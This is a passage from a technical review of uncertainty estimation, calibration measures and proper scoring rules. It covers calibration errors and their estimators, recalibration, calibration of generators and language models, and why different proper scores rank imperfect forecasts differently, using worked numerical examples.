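The entropy in the decomposition is that of the true distribution, but in practice we can calculate only the entropy of the model's own predictions. The two are close if the model is good, but we don't know whether it is. A language model's entropy is low when it repeats a false answer it has learned, and high when it gives varied answers to a question with many good ones. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) similarly criticizes the entropy of a language model's next-token probabilities for not separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

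The variance is also an incomplete measure of ignorance. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, list four sources of epistemic uncertainty: unstable training, limited data, a model too simple to represent the truth, and inputs unlike the training data. Only the first two necessarily make models disagree. *Position* (2025) concludes that current epistemic estimates are fundamentally incomplete because they omit bias. The collapsed zeros support this conclusion, since the variance fell as the models got worse. Low variance shows that retraining would give a similar prediction, which could still be wrong, while high variance is more informative because it shows that at least one of the models is wrong.

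Even the boundary between noise and ignorance depends on the model. In the earlier rain example, knowing whether the morning was overcast lowered the best expected loss, so part of what looked like noise was missing information. Haußmann and colleagues point out that a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's exact motion, though they make an exception for quantum events such as radioactive decay.

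For any concave entropy, the entropy of a mixture equals the average entropy of its parts plus a Bregman information. The algebra does not determine which of these two terms is aleatoric and which is epistemic. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) applies the decomposition to questions such as who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could mean a team or a player. A language model generates several clarifications of the question and then answers each one several times. Variation between clarifications counts as aleatoric, because the question is ambiguous, and variation within a clarification counts as epistemic. In an ensemble, by contrast, variation between models counts as epistemic and variation within a model as aleatoric. Both readings are sensible, but they rest on assumptions about where the variation comes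 from. If a model answers a clear question in several equally correct ways, the method of Walha and colleagues can wrongly count that variation as epistemic.

The choice of score matters most for the epistemic part. Fishkov and colleagues found that total and aleatoric measures ranked inputs similarly under all four scores, while the epistemic rankings differed substantially. In the coin example, the variance measures epistemic uncertainty. Under the Brier score, it is p(1 − p)/n after n tosses, which is about 25 times as large for a fair coin as for one that lands heads 1% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, it is close to 1/(2n) for both coins once each has landed on both sides many times, because this score gives more weight to errors in small probabilities.

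## Calibration beyond class probabilities

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gives a 0.7 probability of rain, on 20% of the days for which she gives 0.2, and so on. She can be calibrated without using all the available information. In the earlier example, the model that predicted 0.4 every morning was calibrated because it rained on 40% of mornings, even though the model ignored whether the morning was overcast.

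### Whole predictions and top labels

A classifier that predicts a list of probabilities, one per class, is canonically calibrated if, among all the inputs that receive the list p, the classes occur with exactly the frequencies in p. The same condition extends to any predicted distribution, and Gruber and Buettner take this general form from Widmann and colleagues. Let Q_P be the distribution of outcomes among all the cases in which the model predicts P. The model is calibrated if Q_P = P for every prediction P, except on a set of probability zero. For example, if a calibrated weather model predicts a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 for the temperature on certain days, the temperatures on those days follow that distribution.

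Most calibration tests for classifiers check only top-label calibration, meaning whether the class with the highest predicted probability is correct as often as that probability implies. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a probability of 0.6 for a harmless growth, 0.3 for a slow cancer and 0.1 for an aggressive one, but the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The top label is right 60% of the time, as it should be, but the aggressive cancer is three times as common as the model predicts.

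Top-label calibration is also easy to achieve without improving a model. Gruber and Buettner replace the highest probability in every prediction with the model's overall accuracy and divide the remaining probability equally among the other classes. The predicted classes stay the same and the top-label calibration error is zero, but the probabilities no longer show which images are hard.

Class-wise calibration checks each class separately, so it can miss errors in the full prediction. Suppose a model makes three predictions for classes A, B and C equally often: (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). The outcome is always A after the first, C after the second and B after the third. Whenever the model gives a class a probability of ½, that class occurs half the time, so the model is class-wise calibrated. Yet given the full prediction, the outcome is certain, and the model gives it a probability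 of only ½. Gruber and Buettner prove that the missed error can be even larger. With 100 classes, the top-label and class-wise errors can both be zero while the root mean squared distance between the prediction p and the true frequencies is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1.41.

Their paper also ranks class-wise calibration as strictly stronger than top-label calibration, but the three-class example contradicts this. If the model breaks ties alphabetically, it predicts A, A and B. It is right two times in three, although its confidence is always ½.

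### Miscalibration, sharpness and entropy

Calibration is one part of a model's expected score. To separate it from the rest, first average the score over the cases that share a prediction P, in which outcomes follow Q_P:

E[S(P,y)] = E[S(P,Q_P)] = E[d(P,Q_P)] + E[H(Q_P)].

Now let Q̄ be the overall distribution of outcomes, and consider a forecaster who predicts Q̄ every time. Her expected score is H(Q̄), and we can split it in the same way:

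H(Q̄) = E[S(Q̄,Q_P)] = E[d(Q̄,Q_P)] + E[H(Q_P)].

Solving for E[H(Q_P)] and substituting gives

E[S(P,y)] = E[d(P,Q_P)] − E[d(Q̄,Q_P)] + H(Q̄).

The first term is miscalibration. The second is sharpness, which meteorologists usually call resolution. It measures how much the outcomes differ between cases with different predictions. The last is the entropy of the overall outcome distribution, which is the same for every model.

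The table applies this to the binary Brier loss for 100 days, 40 of which had rain. It treats the observed frequencies as the true ones.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Frequency of rain | (Forecast − frequency)² | (Frequency − 0.4)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 8 | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 24 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Weighting the rows by the number of days gives a miscalibration of 0.018 and a sharpness of 0.032. The entropy is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the average loss is 0.018 − 0.032 + 0.24 = 0.226. A forecaster who always said 0.4 would be perfectly calibrated but have no sharpness, so her loss would be 0.24.

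Murphy derived this decomposition for the Brier score in 1973, for forecasters who choose from a finite set of probabilities. Bröcker's 2009 version for categorical outcomes and Gruber and Buettner's 2022 version for arbitrary distributions use the same algebra. The general version, however, needs conditions that finite outcomes mostly satisfy automatically. P, Q_P and Q̄ must belong to the class on which the score is proper. The class of normal distributions is therefore too small, since a mixture of different normal distributions is usually not normal. The entropy of Q̄, the average entropy of Q_P, and the expected absolute values of S(P,y) and S(Q̄,y) must also be finite.

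### Proper calibration errors

Gruber and Buettner call the miscalibration term, E[d(P,Q_P)], a proper calibration error. Every proper score has one. For the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true frequencies. For the logarithmic score, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for a kernel score, it is the average squared MMD between P and Q_P. If the score is strictly proper, the error is zero only for a calibrated model. Squared error is not strictly proper, so its calibration error is zero whenever the predicted means are right.

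We need Q_P to calculate this error, but a neural classifier almost never produces exactly the same list of probabilities twice. We therefore usually have only one outcome for each prediction, which is very little evidence about Q_P.

The usual solution is to group similar predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE), still the most common measure, uses only the probability of the top label. It sorts the images into bins by this probability, often 15 of equal width, and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins. Wide bins can make the result too low, because the errors of a model that is underconfident at 0.81 and overconfident at 0.86 can cancel within a bin. Small samples tend to make it too high. If a bin contains 25 images and both the confidence and the true accuracy are 0.8, the observed accuracy differs from 0.8 by 0.063 on average. A perfectly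 calibrated model therefore appears miscalibrated by about six percentage points. With 2,500 images, the average gap is 0.006.

The bias also distorts comparisons between models. If the model's confidence for these images had been 0.9, the true gap would be 0.10, and the average estimate from 25 images would be 0.106. Correcting the confidence to 0.8 removes the whole error but lowers the average estimate only to 0.063, so the correction looks less than half as effective as it is. Gruber and Buettner derive an approximation that shows the same pattern in general, with the ECE estimate falling as the test set grows, and falling fastest for well-calibrated models. They confirm this in a simulation with 100 classes, drawing each label from the predicted probabilities to guarantee perfect calibration.

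Proper calibration errors have no unbiased estimator in general, because we cannot estimate the average entropy of Q_P without bias. Subtracting the lowest possible entropy from the expected score gives an upper bound on the calibration error, and we can estimate this bound without bias. For the Brier score, the lowest entropy is zero, so the bound is the expected score itself. The bound can be loose. In the table, it is 0.226, while the calibration error is 0.018.

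Widmann and colleagues avoid estimating Q_P by using their squared kernel calibration error. For each pair of cases, they multiply the gap between prediction and outcome in one case by the gap in the other, giving more weight to pairs with similar predictions. The error is zero only for a calibrated classifier, and it can be estimated without bias. But the estimate can be negative, and they use it to test whether a model is calibrated, not to measure how miscalibrated it is.

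### Borrowing outcomes from similar predictions

Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, estimate Q_P for a classifier from the outcomes of similar predictions. For a prediction p, the estimate is

Σⱼ k(p,pⱼ)yⱼ / Σⱼ k(p,pⱼ),

where pⱼ and yⱼ are the prediction and outcome in case j, and yⱼ has a 1 for the class that occurred and zeros elsewhere. The weight k is large when the two predictions are close. It comes from the Dirichlet distribution, whose outcomes are themselves lists of probabilities, so none of the weight falls outside the range of possible predictions. Putting this estimate of Q_P into any Bregman divergence gives an estimate of the corresponding calibration error.

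With n cases, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the random error in proportion to 1/√n. The method compares every pair of cases, so ten times as much data takes about a hundred times as much computation. Similar predictions also become rarer as the number of classes grows. In their experiments, Popordanoska and colleagues measured class-wise errors, which involve only one probability at a time.

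They used the estimator to compare two ways of recalibrating image classifiers after training. Temperature scaling divides the network's raw outputs by a single number T before applying the softmax function. With two classes, T = 2 turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.75. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function that maps each predicted probability to an observed frequency. The table gives some of the results, with all errors multiplied by 100.

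| Data and network | KL error before | KL, isotonic | KL, temperature | Squared error before | Squared, isotonic | Squared, temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet164 | 1.58 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16BN | 2.85 | 1.36 | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet56 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet28x10 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

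Temperature scaling had the lower Kullback–Leibler (KL) error in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and data set. Isotonic regression had the lower squared error in 11 and tied in the other. On CIFAR-100, isotonic regression increased the KL error for five of the six networks. Popordanoska and colleagues attribute the difference to the losses the methods minimize, which are the logarithmic loss for temperature scaling and a weighted Brier loss for isotonic regression. The choice of recalibration method therefore depends on which calibration error matters.

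### Measuring the improvement without the level

For some kinds of recalibration, we can measure the improvement without estimating Q_P. Suppose a map h replaces each prediction P with h(P) and never gives two different predictions the same replacement. Cases that shared a prediction still share one, and cases with different predictions still differ. The outcomes in each group are unchanged, and so are the sharpness and the entropy. Only the miscalibration can change, so

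change in expected score = change in calibration error.

Gruber and Buettner prove this for proper scores in general. The difference between the average test-set scores before and after recalibration is therefore an unbiased estimate of the improvement, as long as we choose h using other data.

In the rain table, replacing 0.5 with 0.4 and 0.8 with 0.6 lowers the loss from 0.226 to 0.208. The difference, 0.018, is the original calibration error. Replacing every forecast with 0.4 would also remove the calibration error, but the loss would rise to 0.24, because doing so merges the three groups and leaves no sharpness. No recalibration can increase sharpness, since a function of the prediction contains no new information about the outcome.

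Temperature scaling with a fixed T is invertible, so the result applies to it. Isotonic regression usually maps a range of probabilities to the same value, so a change in the score can also reflect lost sharpness.

The improvement is also a lower bound on the original calibration error. The error after recalibration cannot be negative, so if an invertible map h lowers the expected score by 0.018, the original error was at least 0.018. It could have been much larger if h was a poor correction.

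Gruber and Buettner tested these ideas on the published outputs of image classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They varied the test set from 100 images to its full size and averaged over up to 20,000 random subsets. With small test sets, recalibration sometimes appeared to make a model worse according to the common estimators. With larger test sets, the improvements measured by the same estimators were generally larger. The estimates based on the Brier score stayed nearly constant.

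Their main plots show the square root of the Brier score, for which the equality does not hold. If the Brier score falls from 0.30 to 0.25 and the calibration error from 0.06 to 0.01, both fall by 0.05, but the square root of the Brier score falls by 0.05 and that of the calibration error by 0.14. Their additional results without square roots are therefore stronger evidence, because the Brier score gives an unbiased estimate there. In those results, the other estimators depended on the size of the test set, substantially underestimated the improvement, or both.

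### Correcting a predicted variance

The same result applies to regression. Gruber and Buettner trained a network to predict the mean and variance of property sale prices from a data set with 372 cases and 107 features. With only about 100 training cases, the network was badly overconfident. They replaced each predicted variance v with wv + b, choosing w and b to minimize the Dawid–Sebastiani score on a validation set. This map is invertible unless w = 0, so any fall in the expected score is a fall in the calibration error.

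| Training step | Mean squared error | Average predicted variance, before | Average predicted variance, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 5.87 | 0.83 | 6.89 |
| 1,250 | 3.51 | 0.83 | 4.55 |
| 1,500 | 3.12 | 0.83 | 4.11 |
| 2,000 | 2.57 | 0.82 | 3.32 |

Before recalibration, the predicted variance barely changed as the errors shrank. Afterwards, it shrank with them and was somewhat too large. Recalibration reduced the average ratio of squared error to predicted variance, which should be 1, from 11.33 to 0.82 at step 500 and from 3.51 to 0.79 at step 2,000. The squared kernel calibration error changed erratically during training and did not reflect the improvement in the variance.

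These averages are a weaker test than canonical calibration. Predicted variances that are too large in some cases and too small in others can still have the right average. The Dawid–Sebastiani score uses only means and variances, so an error in the shape of the predicted distribution would not affect it.

### What calibration means for a generator

An image generator without an input makes the same prediction P every time. Q_P is then the overall distribution of real images, the sharpness is zero, and the calibration error is the entire divergence between the distributions of generated and real images. Calibrating such a generator therefore means matching its distribution to that of real images. Under a kernel score, the calibration error is the squared MMD, which we can estimate from samples.

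Calibration is much harder to check when a model takes inputs. A model that turns captions into images probably predicts a slightly different distribution for every caption. If no two captions share a predicted distribution, Q_P is the true distribution of images for the one caption where the model predicts P, and the model is calibrated only if it is exactly right for every caption. The data usually contain only one real image per caption, so researchers have tested weaker or more specific properties.

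Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, call a generator calibrated if chosen averages over its output, such as the share of images in a certain class, match target values. They fine-tune the generator to meet these targets while keeping its distribution as close as possible to the original. This substantially reduced the gaps between averages and targets in models for proteins, images and text, with up to nine billion parameters and hundreds of targets at once. If the targets are the averages in real data, the squared error in these averages is a squared MMD. As with the KID, a generator can meet every target and still have the wrong distribution.

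Another approach is to predict whether the output is accurate. In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) added a small network to a video generator for robots. For each small part of a generated video's compressed representation, the network predicts the probability that the error is below a threshold. They trained it on the Brier score or cross-entropy and found its probabilities well calibrated on robot recordings, as measured by binned calibration errors such as the ECE. The event is binary, so the ordinary binary theory applies, but the probabilities do not show whether the generator produces the right variety of possible videos.

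When the outcome is a single number, we can pool cases with different predictions by computing, for each case, the predicted probability of a value no higher than the one observed. If the predictions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators* (2026) uses this fact to correct models that only produce samples. For continuous outcomes, an even spread is necessary for canonical calibration but not sufficient, because errors in different cases can cancel.

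Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) address this cancellation for scientific images in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*. Their models reconstruct an image from indirect measurements. They want the correct distribution for every measurement, which is a stronger requirement than canonical calibration. For each measurement, they choose a reference point and draw a ball around it that contains, say, half of the model's samples. If the model is right, the ball contains the true image half the time. But suppose two measurements are equally common, and the ball contains the true image 70% of the time for the first and 30% for the second. The average is 50%, so the model passes. Another choice of reference points might give 60% and 40%, which also average 50%. Using the first choice for the first measurement and the second choice for the second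 gives an average of 55%, which reveals the error.

Their loss repeats this check with many reference points and many ways of dividing the measurements. They prove that, for positive and continuous densities, the expected loss is zero only if the model is correct for almost every measurement. They added it to the usual training loss on problems in wave scattering, magnetic resonance imaging and fluid flow. In a separate test, it was the only addition they tried that brought the models within the range expected under calibration on all three. The energy score and the CRPS improved coverage but left the models overconfident on most of the problems. Strict propriety does not guarantee that training on finite batches reaches the correct distribution. In a simple Gaussian example, Remy and colleagues found that when the mean is wrong, the energy score gives only a weak signal for correcting the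 spread.

### Calibration of text

For text, we must first decide what counts as an outcome. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) argues more generally that a language model provides a distribution over language, and that calibration has no clear meaning until someone defines the possible states of the world and how language relates to them.

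*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups answers by meaning, which turns the problem back into classification. In more than 650 evaluations, models that had only been pretrained were generally well calibrated over these groups, even those with at most a billion parameters. Further training could worsen calibration. Of three models based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained one and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one trained on human preferences with DPO. The first two were trained with the logarithmic loss, which is proper, while DPO's loss is not. Reasoning step by step before answering could also harm calibration.

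A different test uses prompts that specify the correct distribution, such as a request to draw a number from a given distribution. Researchers can compare as many samples as they like with that distribution, which they can't do for most prompts because nobody knows the correct distribution of replies. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on prompts that specify a distribution made 12 models substantially better at sampling from kinds of distribution they had not been trained on.

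We still cannot reliably estimate the canonical calibration error of a model that writes long texts or generates images from captions. We can sample from the model to see what it predicts, but estimating Q_P requires many real outcomes from cases with nearly the same predicted distribution. Popordanoska and colleagues' weighting could in principle use a similarity between whole distributions, but close matches would be much rarer than for class probabilities.

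The result about invertible maps still applies. Changing a language model's sampling temperature is invertible if every token has a positive probability, so the change in the logarithmic score of real texts equals the change in the calibration error for whole texts. For a weather model, stretching the samples around their mean by a fixed factor is also invertible, and the change in the CRPS measures the effect on calibration error. Discarding unlikely tokens is generally not invertible, because it can make different distributions identical.

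## Why proper scores rank imperfect models differently

Propriety guarantees that the true distribution gets the best expected score, but it does not determine how the other forecasts rank. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.05, and two forecasters give it probabilities of 0.001 and 0.15.

| Divergence | Forecast of 0.001 | Forecast of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0024 | 0.0100 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.148 | 0.051 |

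The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher, but the logarithmic score ranks the second higher. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because the scores being compared are already expected values.

The road crews from the earlier example show why the two scores rank the forecasts differently. The first forecast leads crews with decision thresholds between 0.001 and 0.05 to leave the road unsalted when they should salt it, and the second leads crews with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.15 to salt needlessly. The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, while the logarithmic score gives much more to those near zero. If both forecasts had been too high, say 0.10 and 0.15, no proper score would have rated 0.15 as better, because every crew that would make the wrong decision using 0.10 would also make it using 0.15, as would some others.

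Proper scores can disagree in the same way about forecasts of continuous quantities. In the earlier example of normal forecasts with half or twice the correct standard deviation, the logarithmic score ranked the wide forecast higher. The CRPS ranks the narrow one higher. When the truth is a standard normal distribution, its divergence is 0.046, against 0.092 for the wide one. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) also uses standard normal outcomes to show that strictly proper scores can rank two forecasting systems differently.

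### When all proper scores agree

*Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) proves that all proper scores rank two forecasters the same way if both use correctly specified models, neither model contains estimation error, and one forecaster has all the information the other has. The better-informed forecaster then ranks higher under every proper score, for the same reason that knowing whether the morning was overcast lowered the expected loss in the rain example. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking can depend on the score.

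One of Patton's examples breaks only the condition on information. The outcome is the sum of a regular shock, a crisis shock and normal noise. The regular shock is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the crisis shock is −5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. One forecaster observes the regular shock and the other observes the crisis shock, and each reports the correct mean given what they know. The first has a mean squared error of 2.19 and the second 2.00, so squared error ranks the second forecaster higher. Many other losses also target the mean, and those that give enough extra weight to high values rank the first forecaster higher.

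Estimation error has a similar effect. In a simulation that resembles US inflation, Patton compared a rule that repeats the last value with a correctly specified model whose coefficients were estimated from 100 observations. Repeating the last value did better under squared error but worse under losses that put more weight on values far from zero. Among actual inflation forecasts, those of the Federal Reserve's staff beat a survey of professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of consumers. These rankings changed under losses that penalize overprediction or underprediction more heavily.

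Navas (2026), in *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry*, describes an exception to this conflict. The outcomes are lists of proportions, such as the shares of different minerals in a rock, and the forecaster predicts their Fréchet mean, a kind of average that minimizes the average squared distance to the outcomes on a curved surface. With at least three proportions and under some regularity conditions, only one loss targets this average, apart from changes that do not affect how it ranks forecasters. In contrast, many losses target the ordinary mean of the same data, and two of them can rank the same pair of forecasters in opposite ways.

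### Wrong correlations

According to *Dependence uncertainty bounds for the energy score and the multivariate Gini mean* (2020), Pinson and Tastu concluded in 2013, from simulations with normal distributions, that the energy score may respond only weakly to errors in the correlation between coordinates. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeated their study and found that forecasting a correlation of 0.3 when the true one is −0.8 raises the energy score by only 5%.

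Scheuerer and Hamill proposed the variogram score in 2015 as a remedy. It compares the differences between coordinates:

S(P,y) = Σ wᵢⱼ(|yᵢ − yⱼ|^a − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^a)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of coordinates, the weights wᵢⱼ are not negative, and a is often ½. Each term is a squared error for a mean, so the score is proper. It is not strictly proper, since adding 10 to every coordinate of the forecast leaves all the differences unchanged. The penalty that Delefosse and colleagues added to the energy score is a variogram score for grid cells one, two and four steps apart. As an alternative they used the CRPS of the predicted waves in the image, which penalizes errors in how much variation there is at each spatial scale.

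Roordink and Hess proposed the Conditional CRPS in *Scoring rule nets*. For two variables, it adds the CRPS of the forecast for the first to the CRPS of the forecast for the second given the observed value of the first. The table compares the three scores for two variables that each have a standard normal distribution.

| Score | Expected score with the true correlation, −0.8 | Expected score with a forecast correlation of 0.3 | Increase |
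|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.843 | 0.884 | 5% |
| Variogram, a = ½ | 0.231 | 0.288 | 25% |
| Conditional CRPS | 0.903 | 1.282 | 42% |

The percentages are only a rough guide, because how well a score tells two forecasts apart depends on the size of the difference relative to its random variation from case to case. *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* also tried a modified energy score with much larger percentage changes and found that it was not necessarily better.

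The Conditional CRPS is strictly proper for distributions that are discrete or have a density, if the means are finite and the score conditions each variable on all earlier ones in some order. Computing it requires the forecast's conditional distributions, which a model that only produces samples does not provide. Roordink and Hess derived formulas for several common families, including mixtures of normal distributions. They trained their networks on a version that conditions each variable on at most one other, to avoid unstable calculations with large matrices. With three or more variables, that version depends only on the distributions of pairs, so it cannot detect every error in the joint distribution.

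### Easy and hard cases

Under the CRPS, a weather station with variable temperatures can affect the total score much more than a calm one. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 degrees at the variable station and 1 degree at the calm one. Anna doubles the standard deviation at the calm station and is exactly right at the variable one. Ben is exactly right at the calm station and overstates the standard deviation by 30% at the variable one. Anna's error adds 0.092 to the expected CRPS and Ben's adds 0.110, so Anna gets the better score even though her relative error is much larger.

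The remedy is the logarithmic version of the CRPS described earlier. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Bolin and Wallin proposed it in 2023 as the scaled CRPS. Doubling the standard deviation of a normal forecast worsens the expected score by 0.137 at any station, and overstating it by 30% worsens the score by 0.023, so Ben ranks higher. Neither weighting is right for every purpose. The variable station should count for more if, for example, a heating company loses money in proportion to the error in degrees, but the difference in spreads should not affect the ranking if the stations are a test of how well a method works in general.

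### Why no proper score can settle how heavy a tail is

Insurers and flood planners need to know how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that for any proper score, a forecast can get this rate badly wrong and still have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

The proof mixes the truth Q with a small amount of a distribution R that has a heavier tail. Let the forecast be P = (1 − λ)Q + λR. However small λ is, the probability that P gives to outcomes above x eventually exceeds the true one by any factor, as x increases. But P is the best forecast when outcomes follow P itself, so S(P,P) ≤ S(Q,P). Writing both sides as averages over Q and R, and using S(R,R) ≤ S(P,R), gives

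d(P,Q) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × d(Q,R).

If d(Q,R) is finite, the right-hand side goes to zero with λ, while the tail of P stays too heavy.

The bound is even simpler for the logarithmic score. The density of P is at least 1 − λ times that of Q, so P's loss exceeds Q's by at most −log(1 − λ). For example, if Q is a standard normal distribution and P mixes in 1% of a Cauchy distribution, the expected loss rises by at most 0.01, but the probability of an outcome above 10 rises from less than 1 in 10²³ to about 1 in 3,000.

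Asking forecasters for a single number that describes the tail doesn't help either. Measures of tail heaviness assign a mixture of two distributions the value of the heavier-tailed one. Suppose a loss elicited such a measure, and take two distributions with different values. As the mixing proportion changes, the difference between the expected losses of reporting the two values changes linearly from positive to negative, so at some mixture the two reports tie. But one of them is the correct value for that mixture and should have a strictly lower expected loss, so no such loss exists. Brehmer and Strokorb also show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of elicitable summaries determines such a measure, whereas two are enough to determine the variance.

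*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem remains even if we use many proper scores at once, so that each bad tail is exposed by at least one of them. Suppose that, for some fixed c > 0, every forecast with too heavy a tail has a divergence of at least c from the truth under some score in the collection. Applying this to the mixture P, the inequality above implies that d(Q,R) is at least c(1 − λ)/λ for some score in the collection. Since λ can be arbitrarily small, the largest divergence in the collection is infinite whenever the true distribution R has a heavier tail than the forecast Q. The collection therefore cannot rank a forecast with a slightly light tail above one with a very light tail.

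### What weighted scores can do about rare events

To focus on extremes, one could score forecasters only on the days when an extreme occurred, but this would make a proper score improper. If only rainy days count, the best forecast is always a 100% chance of rain.

Weighted scores instead put the weight on questions chosen in advance. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

∫w(x)(F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where w might be 1 above the height of a flood barrier and 0 below it. The integrand is still the Brier loss for each threshold, so the score is proper. It ignores errors below the barrier, and is therefore not strictly proper in general. The same score results from replacing every value below the barrier with the barrier's height and then computing the ordinary CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel describe how this idea extends to other kernels, either by transforming outcomes before comparing them or by multiplying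 k(x,y) by w(x)w(y).

These scores help when the question is about a specific level, such as how often a river will rise above eight metres, and the data contain enough cases near that level. The impossibility result still applies to them because they are proper scores. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often care less about the limiting behaviour of the tail than about a high quantile or the average loss beyond it. The quantile is elicitable on its own, and the average loss is elicitable jointly with the quantile.

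Allen and colleagues propose checking the calibration of the tail by testing whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as predicted, and whether the excesses have the predicted sizes. Both checks are necessary. In one example, waiting times follow an exponential distribution whose rate varies from case to case, and the forecaster draws her rates from the right distribution but independently of the true ones. On average, her forecasts give the right frequency of long waits. But the longest waits occur when the true rate is low, which she does not know, so the excesses she predicts are far too small. These checks can diagnose a bad tail, but unlike a score they do not rank forecasts.

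### What a kernel compares

With images and text, the choice of kernel can matter as much as the choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores. Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs, all sharp. Model A produces the right mix of animals, but every image is blurred. Model B produces sharp images, but 70% of them are cats. Suppose also that each image is a point in a plane, where cats and dogs are 10 units apart and blurring moves an image 1 unit at right angles to the line between them. The table gives each model's divergence from the real images under the Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − y‖²).

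| Kernel score | Model A, blurred | Model B, too many cats |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, γ = 1 | 0.632 | 0.080 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.01 | 0.014 | 0.051 |
| Energy score | 0.525 | 0.400 |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.01, on features that omit blur | 0 | 0.051 |

With γ = 1, a blurred cat has little similarity to a sharp one, so model A does badly. With γ = 0.01, the two count as almost identical, so only the mix of animals matters. People usually describe γ in terms of the bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. A smaller γ means a larger bandwidth.

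In the last row, the kernel compares features from a network that recognizes animals but discards blur, so model A gets a perfect score. The same can happen with text. If an embedding model gives nearly the same vector to "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe", a kernel score on those vectors will barely penalize a model that confuses them.

A sum of kernels is also a kernel, so a score can combine several bandwidths or several networks, though the weights of the terms still determine which errors it penalizes most. The kernel must not depend on the forecast. If each model's own samples set the bandwidth, the proof of propriety no longer applies, and a model might lower its loss by changing how the score measures similarity. Setting the bandwidth in advance from separate real data avoids this problem.

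### Choosing a score for tabular models

Tabular foundation models are networks that are first trained on many tables and then predict missing values in a new table from its other rows. Many output whole distributions, but popular benchmarks mainly evaluate the predicted means. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) studied how the choice of score affects the training and evaluation of these models.

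The first comparison uses five artificial forecasts of the curve sin(x) between −3 and 3, each of which puts all its probability on one value. The energy score of such a forecast is its absolute error raised to the power β. Forecast A is off by 0.1 everywhere, and forecast B is exact except for an error of 2 over a stretch of length 0.4. At β = 0.2, their average losses are 0.63 and 0.08, and B ranks first of the five. At β = 2, their losses are 0.01 and 0.27, and B falls to fourth.

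They then fine-tuned a version of the model TabPFN on different scores and tested each result on many regression data sets. The model fine-tuned on a particular score was often not the best on that score. The model fine-tuned with β = 0.5 ranked among the best at every value of β they tested, while models fine-tuned with larger values were not consistently the best at those values. Fine-tuning on squared error lowered the root mean squared error by about 1% on average, but some scores that depend on the density improved less or got worse. The experiments do not explain these results, but Landsgesell and colleagues suggest that the training score interacts with the length of training, the model's capacity and other settings, and recommend tuning it too.

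Earlier work offers partial explanations. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, found that training on the evaluation score helps only if the model is close enough to the true process for the score to reward what it is meant to reward. Patton adds that training on a different loss can give more stable estimates in a small sample, which may outweigh the disadvantage of optimizing a slightly different target.

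When the model is too simple, different losses can favor very different fits. In one of Patton's examples, the outcome is x² plus noise, x is normal with mean and variance 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line. The best slope is 2 under squared error, 1 under a loss that gives more weight to low forecasts, and 4 under one that gives more weight to high forecasts, although all three losses target the mean.

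### Improper scores in survival analysis

All the disagreements so far are between proper scores, but people who adapt a proper score to a new kind of data can also make it improper without noticing. In medical studies, data are often censored, meaning that researchers know only that a patient was still alive when the study ended or when the patient left it. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Rindt and colleagues found in 2022 that two popular scores for censored data, the survival-CRPS and the integrated Brier score, are improper.

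Suppose 40 of 100 patients die in the first year and none in the second, but 30 of the 60 survivors leave the study during the second year. We could score predictions of death within two years by applying the Brier loss only to patients whose status at two years is known. That leaves 40 deaths and 30 survivors, so the forecast that scores best for each patient is 40/70, or 0.57, instead of the correct 0.40. Exaggerated risks score better because patients who die early have less time to leave the study.

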